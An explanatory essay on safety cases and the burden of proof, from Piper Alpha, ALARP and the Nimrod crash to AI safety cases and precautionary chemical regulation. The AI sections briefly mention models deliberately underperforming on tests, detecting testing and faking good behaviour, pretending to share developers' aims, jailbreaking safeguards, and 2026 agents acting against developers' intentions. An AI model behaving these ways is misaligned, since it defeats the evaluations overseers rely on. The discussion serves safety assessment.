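Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the worst accident in the industry's history. On 6 July 1988, night-shift workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea tried to restart a pump that was out of service for maintenance. They didn't know that someone had removed a safety valve from its pipework. Flammable liquid leaked out and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, thought this was the most likely explanation, although much of the equipment was still on the seabed and key witnesses had died.

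Occidental, the platform's operator, had a permit system that was supposed to prevent this sort of mix-up. Vielvoye (1990), reporting on Cullen's findings for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, wrote that managers had taken the lack of reported problems as a sign that the system was working. They had inferred "safe" from "not shown to be dangerous", as NASA's managers did when shuttles kept coming back with damaged seals.

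The government's inspections had made a similar mistake possible. Inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, shortly before the fire, and missed faults that Cullen considered easy to find. He called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use". They were so likely to miss hazards that a clean result was almost no evidence of safety. Frank Dobson, an opposition MP, told Parliament that the energy department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations (Hansard, 1990). But Cullen did not think hiring more inspectors would be enough, and he questioned whether inspections of this type could ever show how well a company was managing safety.

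Until then, the government had applied one set of rigid rules to every platform, as Oil and Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes. Cullen worried that companies would concentrate on following the rules and overlook hazards the rules did not mention. He wanted most regulations to set goals instead, and each operator to find the hazards on its own platform and show that it had them under control. A new platform would not start work until the regulator accepted its safety case.

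The government agreed, and the regulations took effect in 1993. Existing platforms could keep running until November 1995 while their owners prepared a case. After that, an operator had to have an approved case for each installation "or close it down", in the words of Oil and Gas Journal's *Watching the World U.K. Safety Cases*.

*One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment* (Wendes, 1992) quotes Cullen's view that a company should make the assessment primarily "to assure itself that its operations are safe" and only secondarily to convince the regulator. Wendes worked on BP's safety cases and found it hard to keep to that order, because the engineers were always trying to predict what the regulator would want. He also warned that calculated risk figures look authoritative, so people soon forget how many assumptions went into them.

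It is hard to say how much safer the new system made the North Sea. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, took over offshore safety after the inquiry. When HSE evaluated the regulations, it found evidence that risk had fallen substantially and that the regulations had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. However, HSE was judging its own system, and the government had introduced other measures after the fire, including emergency shutdown valves. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool.

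### As low as reasonably practicable

No platform is free of risk, so a safety case has to say how much risk is acceptable. British law usually requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the idea to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The judges held that an owner may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it takes is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert.

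This rule puts the burden of proof on the operator. HSE presumes that the operator will adopt any measure that reduces the risk, unless the operator shows that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would clearly be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not.

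Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure is worth adopting only if its benefit *B* is greater than its cost *C*. Under ALARP, the operator must adopt it unless *C* is greater than *kB*, where *k* is a number above 1. Suppose a fire wall would cost £5 million and the reduction in risk is worth £2 million. Under the ordinary analysis, the wall is not worth building. But if *k* is 3, ALARP requires the operator to build it, because the cost is below £6 million. HSE gives no fixed value for *k*, which depends on judgement and rises with the size of the risk.

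Britain's Health and Safety Executive says it is a common mistake to think that a risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) can't cause an accident, or that operators must adopt every precaution anyone can think of. For most hazards, inspectors compare what an operator does with recognised good practice. A new technology may have none, in which case its operator has to weigh each risk against the cost of reducing it.

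### The Nimrod

In September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

According to passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case had taken almost four years to write and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had failed to identify the fire risks from a hot-air duct and from a modification that let the aircraft refuel in flight. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified these risks and that the crew would not have died.

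Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe this will see a safety case as paperwork to confirm it. According to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the safety case left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified". So for 70% of the listed hazards, nobody had finished working out whether the danger was under control. The safety case itself contained evidence that the Nimrod had not been shown to be safe, but people treated the document's existence as assurance.

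Thirty years of flying was only weak evidence about whether an ageing aircraft would develop a leak, and it could not replace an inspection of the duct.

In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", in which the armed forces routinely paid contractors to write long documents that few people read. The faults he listed included obscure language, too little input from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and audits that checked only whether someone had followed the process. He had proposed calling the documents "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for danger. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, but the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

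### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In *NYTimes* (2014), an email thread among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her concern that regulators may also adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they ought to be challenging it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so.

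Other engineers doubted that safety cases were especially vulnerable to confirmation bias. In the same thread, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias was such a big problem, it didn't affect the engineers who certify civil aircraft in the United States, where manufacturers mostly show that they comply with detailed rules. *Safety Cases* (Habli, 2020) replies that some of Leveson's objections rest on false premises but accepts that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, citing research that found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without such bias.

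If so, one way to limit the bias is to make the search for flaws a compulsory part of the case. Whoever writes the case lists every reason they can find why the argument might fail, which engineers call "defeaters", and then answers each one or admits that they can't. On the imaginary oil platform, one defeater is that the wind might blow smoke into the shelter's air intake. The company could answer it with a wind-tunnel test, or remove it by adding a second intake on the other side. If it can do neither, it has to state the doubt so that the reviewer can decide whether it matters.

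Some engineers also recommend writing a "countercase", an argument that the system is unsafe. For the Nimrod, that would have meant asking someone to explain how leaking fuel could reach something hot enough to ignite it. The countercase's value depends on who writes it, since authors who want approval may list only the objections they can easily answer. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a safety case whose authors raised all the objections themselves and answered every one.

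### "The model cannot do X"

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot do X and therefore cannot cause Y. Lee and colleagues give "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as an example of a claim. An inability argument about cyberattacks might run as follows:

1. **Top claim:** releasing this model, with these tools and to these users, will not noticeably raise the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack.
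2. **Pathways:** the model could raise that risk only in certain ways, such as by helping an amateur write malicious software or by breaking into a network on its own.
3. **Required ability:** each of these would require the model to do some difficult task, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software.
4. **Stand-in task:** a model that could do the real task could also do an easier version that evaluators can safely set.
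5. **Test result:** the model failed the easier version, even when skilled evaluators gave it good tools and many attempts.

If steps 2 to 5 are all correct, the top claim follows. The great advantage of this argument is that nobody has to know what the model would choose to do or whether its safeguards work, because a model that cannot find the flaw is harmless in this respect, whoever is using it.

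Each step can fail, however. The safety case may omit a pathway, or the stand-in task may be harder than expected in a way that doesn't matter to an attacker. How much a clean test result proves depends on how likely the evaluators were to draw out the ability if the model had it. The result would be misleading if the model deliberately did badly, or if a user later connected it to a better tool and the case didn't cover that possibility.

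Feakins and colleagues found that an argument is missing from one published safety case template for cyberattacks. The template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. In the list above, that would mean going straight from step 5 to step 1.

Inability arguments also expire. Once a model can do X, its developer needs a different reason to call it safe.

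### An example case for safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that already has the knowledge to help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above some threshold *T*. The safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, separate programs that block harmful questions and answers, and bans for users who keep trying.

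The developer first measures how hard the safeguards are to beat. Experts write a set of dangerous requests, and a paid "red team" tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each member gets the assistant to fulfil and how long it takes. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer lets the red team stay logged in. A separate team tries to get round the bans to estimate how much time a real user would lose to them, and the developer adds that to the red team's time.

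Next, the developer converts this time into risk. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts per year, *D* the average harm from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the share of attackers who spend time *t*, and *p*(*t*) their chance of success. The expected harm per year is:

Risk = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success. Safeguards reduce it by making attackers take longer. If an amateur with an unprotected assistant would need 30 days to reach a given chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60, he needs 90 days for the same chance, and many attackers will have given up by then.

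The safety case concerns the risk the assistant adds, compared with a world in which it does not exist. Suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success would kill 1,000 people. If the average chance of success is 1% without the assistant, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. With an unprotected assistant, the chance might be 3%, which means 300 deaths. If safeguards bring it down to 1.2%, the toll is 120, so the assistant adds 20. A developer with a threshold of 25 added deaths a year could release it. But if the chance were really 1.5%, the assistant would add 50 deaths a year, twice the threshold. Whether the developer could release the assistant would therefore depend on a difference of 0.3 percentage points, and nobody can estimate such chances that precisely.

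Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their formula a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They recommend cautious estimates but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. They admit that their case works poorly when an attacker needs only a few answers or can do damage within days, because the developer would not have time to react.

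Reaction time matters because someone may discover a jailbreak after release. The imaginary developer therefore keeps its red team working and promises to fix the safeguards, or restrict access, within a month of seeing the risk approach the threshold. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after all the safeguards suddenly failed, so responding within a month was fast enough. The authors call the one-month figure arbitrary.

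The whole case rests on 11 lowest-level claims, including that the test requests resemble real ones, that the red team is better than the amateurs, and that the developer will keep its promises. A reviewer who was 99% confident in each claim could be at least 89% confident in all 11 together. At 95% each, that minimum falls to 45%. The assistant might be safe even if some of the claims were false, but the argument would no longer show that it is. For several claims, the main evidence is "expert assessment", and its strength depends largely on who the experts are and whether they explain their reasons.

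Another of the 11 claims is that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. In 2025, part of the evidence was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer could not simply reuse that evidence for a model like Mythos 5.2, which often considers whether it is being tested. The authors also argue that a model with bad goals of its own would be unlikely to want to help amateurs, which does not depend on how good models are at noticing tests.

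### What safety engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case and left out most of the method. Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly write about release, when a developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers begin the safety case when they start designing and keep it up to date until the last aircraft retires. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

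Under this proposal, developers would list hazards before training a model. For each hazard, the developer would first try to eliminate it and, if that was impossible, make the harm less likely or less severe. It would then record the remaining risk and name the person who accepted it. For example, a developer worried about a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons cannot remove every relevant page from the training data. It can train the model to refuse, measure how often that fails, add further guardrails, and record the risk that is left. Training the model to refuse may also make it more likely to flatter its users, and someone has to accept that risk too.

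Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for two hazards, weapons knowledge and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For both, they ask for evidence from development, release and the period after release.

Some AI researchers count a harm as relevant only if it would cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues also object to this focus on catastrophes. They question whether training a model towards slightly wrong goals becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches a billion dollars. In most industries, engineers would list the fault as a hazard from the start and then work out how much harm it could do.

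The criticism about timing applies to some work more than to others. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and about half of their argument concerns what happens after release. But they start with a finished model and do not ask whether the developer should have trained it differently.

AI researchers also have a reason to rely so heavily on tests. Aircraft engineers know from long experience which design decisions make an engine safer, so a record of good decisions is strong evidence. Nobody knows nearly as much about how training produces a model's behaviour, so a developer could document every careful choice and still end up with a dangerous model. Feakins and colleagues themselves accept that many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering will be hard to apply to AI, and that AI lacks the industry standards that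 engineers in other fields use to derive their safety requirements.

ALARP is also difficult to transfer. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, a standard risk assessment would treat the severity as infinite. They suggest that ALARP would ease this problem because a developer could stop adding safeguards once their cost became grossly disproportionate. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a strict reading of ALARP would require every possible safeguard, including not building the model. To use ALARP, a developer would first have to put a finite value on the harm.

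### Should developers bear the burden?

All these proposals assume that the developer should have to make the case. AI researchers have argued about that assumption since at least 2023, when some of them objected to colleagues' view that a company should be free to release a model as long as outside evaluators found nothing wrong with it. That rule leaves it to a small team of evaluators to find the danger. The objectors wanted developers to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a model was safe, either to a government body or to a reviewer it had approved. They compared this with how drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medicine. Supporters have called the approach "affirmative safety".

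There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They know how they trained the model, and they can afford tests that an outside team can't. Having to convince a sceptical reviewer also gives them a reason to invent better evaluations. If they could release any model that evaluators failed to show was dangerous, they would benefit from weak evaluations.

Critics answered that nobody knows how to meet this burden. One wrote that such a rule would make sense if people understood which types of model were safe and wanted developers to stick to them, but that nobody had this understanding, so the rule would amount to a ban on AI development. Some pointed out that the FDA has kept useful medicines off the market by being too cautious, and others worried that strict rules would hold back a responsible developer and let a careless one get ahead. Supporters denied that they wanted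 a ban, but they had no settled answer about what evidence would be enough. One suggestion was a nearly complete understanding of how a model makes its decisions, which was far beyond what anyone could achieve.

The critics are right that the strictest version of the rule, which requires proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt, would stop safe and dangerous models alike, because even a harmless model would fail it. This is a serious drawback, but it doesn't follow that evaluators should have to prove a model is dangerous. They don't know how to find every danger either, so models that are dangerous in ways nobody can yet detect would go on sale.

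The objection also depends on what a developer must show and how conclusively. A developer can make a reasonable inability argument for a weak model, and might show that safeguards keep one kind of misuse below a stated threshold. A rule that required only claims like these, with less than certainty, would delay some models without banning them all. One of the critics suggested a similar rule, a "burden of evidence" that a developer could meet by reporting how hard it had looked for problems and what it had found. That would be easier to satisfy, but a developer could still pass after looking hard in the wrong places.

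Britain's experience with offshore platforms offers some support for each side. Operators were able to write acceptable safety cases, and the government gave them time by letting existing platforms keep running while they did so. But the operators could draw on decades of knowledge about fire, steel and escape routes, and we don't yet have equivalent knowledge about AI models.

### Evidence first

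After a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted against their developers' intentions, people in the industry began to discuss having outside groups verify companies' safety cases and their commitments to slow down. Ajeya Cotra, who works on independent evaluations of AI models at the research organisation METR, thinks this discussion has got ahead of the science. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to "verify" or "disprove". No company had published a set of claims that covered all the important questions.

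A developer making a precise claim would specify which model the claim is about, how they measured the behaviour, and what result would prove the claim wrong. For example, "In 1,000 runs with planted misbehaviour, our monitor caught at least 950 cases" is much easier to check than "Our monitoring catches most serious misbehaviour." Cotra says that even good scores on published tests of alignment (how well a model's goals match what its developers intended) are hard to interpret, because a company may simply have trained the model to do well on the tests.

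She proposes producing far more evidence before trying to verify anything. Companies would publish more of what they know, and outside investigators would work as scientists do, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for inventive ways to test them. The investigators would publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers could disagree with their conclusions.

Publishing safety cases in detail would let rival companies copy what works. Competition and the law make it difficult for them to share this information privately. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed because they gain less from going fast. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator's investigation was rigorous or friendly to the company, which they can't do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

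Complete openness is impossible, since companies have trade secrets and investigators have limited time. When METR reported on one of the 2026 incidents, it described its methods but did not publish the prompts or code it used. Publishing evidence makes it easier to catch a bad argument, but companies still choose much of what outsiders see.

Cotra's proposal is compatible with safety cases, which are only as good as the evidence in them. Feakins and colleagues report a more hostile view from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that writing safety cases harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering that evidence, hazard by hazard, from the start of development.

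Better evidence will take time to produce, and in the meantime companies have to decide whether to train and release models. Cotra wants them to slow down as much as their own safety work requires, and eventually to follow shared technical standards enforced across the industry and between countries. Until those standards exist, the company that writes the safety argument for a model will usually also decide whether the argument is good enough.

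## Precautionary rules: acting before the danger is proved

Regulators often have to decide about a product before anyone has made a convincing case that it is safe or proved that it is harmful. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such decisions. All of them permit or require action against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it, but they treat missing evidence differently. People who argue about "the" precautionary principle often have different rules in mind.

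### Rio, Brussels and Wingspread

The best-known precautionary rule is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on in 1992. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government that does nothing can still argue that the threat is minor or the remedy too expensive, but not that it has to wait for proof. Principle 15 does not specify how much evidence is needed to establish a "threat".

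The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is more specific about when and how officials may act. They must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as the data allow. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, they may restrict the product or do nothing. Any restriction must be proportionate, and officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but funding research or warning the public may be enough.

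The restrictions are also provisional: they last until the science improves, however long that takes. Authorities may therefore impose a restriction when evidence is missing, but someone must then work to find that evidence. The Commission cited the European ban on exports of British beef, meant to stop the spread of mad cow disease. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the ban, ruling that the authorities did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent.

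A third version came from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, in January 1998. Their statement, published by SEHN (the Science and Environmental Health Network), adds that the proponent of an activity, and not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". Missing evidence then counts against whoever wants to go ahead. CalEPA (2003), California's environmental agency, reprinted in an appendix a handbook that defends this change, arguing that the public has usually had to prove a substance dangerous while its makers have enjoyed the presumption of innocence. But the Wingspread statement sets no standard of proof, so it could mean that companies must show that a product is probably safe, or that they must remove all doubt, which is much harder.

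Suppose a company wants to sell a new seed coating. Laboratory tests suggest that it disorients bees, but nobody has studied hives in the field. Under the Rio version, officials can't cite the missing field study as a reason to postpone an affordable restriction. Under the Commission's version, they may keep the coating off flowering crops while someone does the study. Under the Wingspread version, the company has to do the study itself and show that the coating is safe before selling it. All three can lead to a restriction before anyone knows whether the coating harms bees.

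In 1987, ministers from the countries around the North Sea agreed that they might have to limit pollution before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" linked it to damage. In 1990 they used stronger wording, promising to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". This promise covered only substances that were toxic, long-lasting and liable to build up in living things. The substances had therefore been shown to be hazardous, though nobody had yet shown that particular emissions were doing particular harm.

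### When the seller must produce the evidence

The Commission declined to apply the Wingspread rule to everything. According to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of EU policy, consumers in Europe usually have to show that a product is dangerous. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, which the law treats as hazardous until their makers prove otherwise.

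American drug law reached this position in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing whether its solvent was poisonous. The medicine killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. However, if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling the drug.

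In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. By early 1961 she had seen a report that the drug might damage nerves, but she did not know that it caused birth defects. Doctors in Germany and Australia warned of the birth defects late that year, after thousands of children had been born with severely shortened limbs. Kelsey's decision to withhold approval would have been just as reasonable if the drug had turned out to be harmless.

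In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling them. A later review of more than 3,400 drug products introduced between 1938 and 1962 found that about 1,000 did not work. But the economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists doubted that the law was responsible for the whole fall. The size of the loss is hard to settle because nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner, as doctors often can with patients harmed by a bad one.

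The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 under the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data about its properties. The rule also covered chemicals already on the market, with deadlines that ran until 2018. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances.

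The slogan makes REACH sound more like drug law than it is. Registering a substance does not mean the agency has approved it, and the agency examines only some of the files in depth. Sellers have to produce data, but for most substances the authorities must still show an unacceptable risk before they can impose a restriction. Only certain substances of very high concern require companies to get permission for each use.

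### When the regulator must prove the danger

In the United States, the courts have twice struck down major limits on substances that everyone agreed could cause cancer.

Benzene is a chemical in petrol and many solvents. By the mid-1970s studies had shown that it caused leukaemia in workers who breathed a lot of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence about the risk at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that a substance that causes cancer has no safe level unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

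The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, observed that the policy relied on nobody having shown that there was no leukaemia risk at the old limit, whether or not there was any evidence of one. He wrote that OSHA expected industry to prove a safe level "apparently beyond a shadow of a doubt". Boisjoly used nearly the same words about having to prove Challenger unsafe. Four justices held that OSHA had exceeded its powers by putting this burden on industry, and a fifth voted against the limit because he thought Congress had given OSHA too much discretion.

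In a part of the opinion that only three justices supported, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that benzene at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a *significant risk*. It did not have to prove that anyone would die. He considered a one-in-a-billion risk of death from drinking chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but said a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand risk from breathing petrol fumes. OSHA could therefore meet the burden by showing that the risk was probably around one in a thousand. It could also rely on cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

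OSHA then estimated the risk in numbers and, in 1987, set the limit at 1 part per million again. The Supreme Court had not ruled on whether the old limit was safe, and it apparently was not. In *Quantitative Assessment of Lives Lost Due to Delay in the Regulation of Occupational Exposure to Benzene* (1989), William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated that exposures above the new limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths.

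Evidence too weak to justify an exposure limit can still justify monitoring. After the benzene decision, the government considered the dust in cottonseed oil mills and, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court brief, found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would reduce. But all the medical experts thought the dust had some biological effect, and they recommended regular health checks for the workers, partly to find out how large the risk was. Stevens had similarly suggested that OSHA could monitor workers whose exposure was below a legal limit and tighten the limit if they fell ill.

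In the asbestos case, the regulator had even shown the danger, and it still lost. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review new chemicals before they went on sale, but the tens of thousands already in use could stay on the market without testing (Rothschild, 2023, *Unreasonable Risk*). To restrict one of them, the EPA had to find that it posed an "unreasonable risk". The agency chose asbestos as its test case, spent ten years on it, and in 1989 banned most uses. It expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

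In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer, but objected that the EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation, when the law required it to choose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy. The agency had not estimated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save. Its own figures implied that banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved. The EPA replied that the ban would save more lives after 2000, which it had not counted, but the judges would not let it use uncounted benefits to justify any cost, however high. The agency had also refused to consider the harm from substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer.

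The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that law for the next 25 years. Many people concluded that if the agency could not ban asbestos after a decade of work, the burden was impossible to meet. But Rothschild, who studied the agency's archives, concluded that it could have justified the ban if it had put numbers on benefits it already had the information to estimate. The verdict alone therefore doesn't show whether the side with the burden of proof lacked evidence or presented it badly.

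### What changed in 2016

Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy, and it must ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though not when deciding what to do about it. It can now order companies to test a chemical without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. Companies used to be able to start producing a new chemical if the EPA did nothing for 90 days, but now they have to wait for the agency to decide on its safety. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA must work through a list of priorities, but it still has to show that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk before restricting it.

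That is still difficult. In 2020 the EPA found that methylene chloride, a solvent common in paint strippers, posed an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of its 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). In 2024 it banned 40 of them. The Fifth Circuit struck down the rule in September 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The judges found errors of law and too little evidence, and they threw out both the finding of unreasonable risk and the bans, so companies don't have to follow the bans for now.

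A November 2026 case was decided on a different burden, the challengers' burden of showing that they had the right to sue. The EPA had banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American industry still used. Chemical industry associations thought the ban went too far, while a union and health groups thought it did not go far enough. According to ADAO (2026), an asbestos campaign group that was one of the challengers, the government's lawyer told the judges that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear what it could ever ban. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge without reaching that question, because none of the groups had properly met their burden.

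Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. But it survived because the challengers failed to meet their burden, so the decision does not show whether the EPA had met its own.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

None of these cases shows where the burden of proof *ought* to lie. That depends partly on how much each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a product is hazardous, *L* the loss that a precaution would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the precaution. On average, the precaution pays if:

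*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a delay would cost 10 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 if the hazard is real. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the hazard is real is above 1%. The expected loss is 20 at a 2% chance, which justifies the delay, and 5 at a 0.5% chance, which does not.

If a regulator should delay any product with more than a 1% chance of being hazardous, it should delay one that is 98% likely to be harmless. An outsider who trusts the regulator's arithmetic can infer from the delay only that the regulator put the chance of a hazard above 1%. The estimate could have been 2% or 90%.

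With the same numbers, a delay should end once test results bring the chance of a hazard below 1%. In the earlier example of an AI model with a 20% chance of a hazard, one clean result from a test with 90% sensitivity reduced the chance to 2.6%, so the delay should continue. A second clean result, if the two tests are independent, would reduce it to about 0.3%, and the developer should go ahead.

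*C*/*L* acts as a standard of proof, which can be far lower than "more likely than not" and falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss were a million instead of 1,000, a precaution costing 10 would be justified at a one-in-100,000 chance of that loss. This is the best argument for treating a possible catastrophe differently from a possible nuisance. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate *L*, because a large enough loss will justify almost any precaution.

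Often nobody knows *p*. If experts' estimates run from 0.5% to 2%, the formula favors releasing the product under some estimates and delaying it under others. A default is most useful in such cases because it produces a decision without agreement on a number. A regulator can still choose a sensible default by asking which mistake would usually be worse for products of that kind.

### Waiting for information

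People can often wait, learn something and decide again, but the simple formula treats a precaution as a choice made once. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the chance to learn and reconsider gives an extra reason to avoid a step that nobody can undo.

Suppose the chance of a hazard is 0.5%, the loss would be 1,000 and permanent, and banning the product for ever would cost 10. A one-year delay would use up 1 of that 10, and a study during the year would reveal for certain whether the hazard exists. The expected costs are:

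- **release now:** 0.5% of 1,000, which is 5
- **ban for ever:** 10
- **wait a year and study:** 1 for the delay, plus a 0.5% chance of having to give up the remaining 9, which is about 1.05 in total

Waiting is much the best option, even though a permanent ban would be worse than releasing the product now. But with these numbers, and no false alarms, the wait is justified only if the study has at least a 20% chance of detecting a real hazard. If the study could not detect the hazard at all, the year's delay would only add a loss of 1 to the expected loss of 5. Someone who asks for more time should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn from it.

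The case for waiting is also weaker if the damage is reversible. If the company could spot the problem early and withdraw the product after a loss of only 20, the expected loss from releasing it now would be 0.1, less than the loss from delay. Sometimes the evidence can only come from using the product, as was largely true of driverless cars. Precautions can also do permanent harm, for instance when a patient dies waiting for a drug.

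### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. This version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative, and makes the proponent of an activity prove it safe. He did not object to the weak version, which allows a government to act before it is certain of a harm, because hardly anyone disputes it.

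Regulation also creates risks. Banning asbestos exposes people to substitutes that may cause cancer, and holding back a drug leaves sick people untreated. Nobody can prove in advance that such measures will do no harm, so a rule against unproven risks forbids them, and it also forbids doing nothing. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and they dislike losing what they have more than missing a benefit they never had.

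A defender of the Wingspread statement could reply that the burden of proof falls on people who propose an *activity*, such as selling a chemical, and that a ban is not an activity in this sense. That avoids the contradiction but does not help people harmed by the ban. The statement also calls for decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action. Doing so would reveal the neglected risks, but the statement gives no method for choosing among the alternatives.

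Sunstein still supported precaution against the worst possible outcomes. He proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which governments should take special care to avoid disasters whose probability nobody can estimate, while considering the costs of the precautions and the new risks they create.

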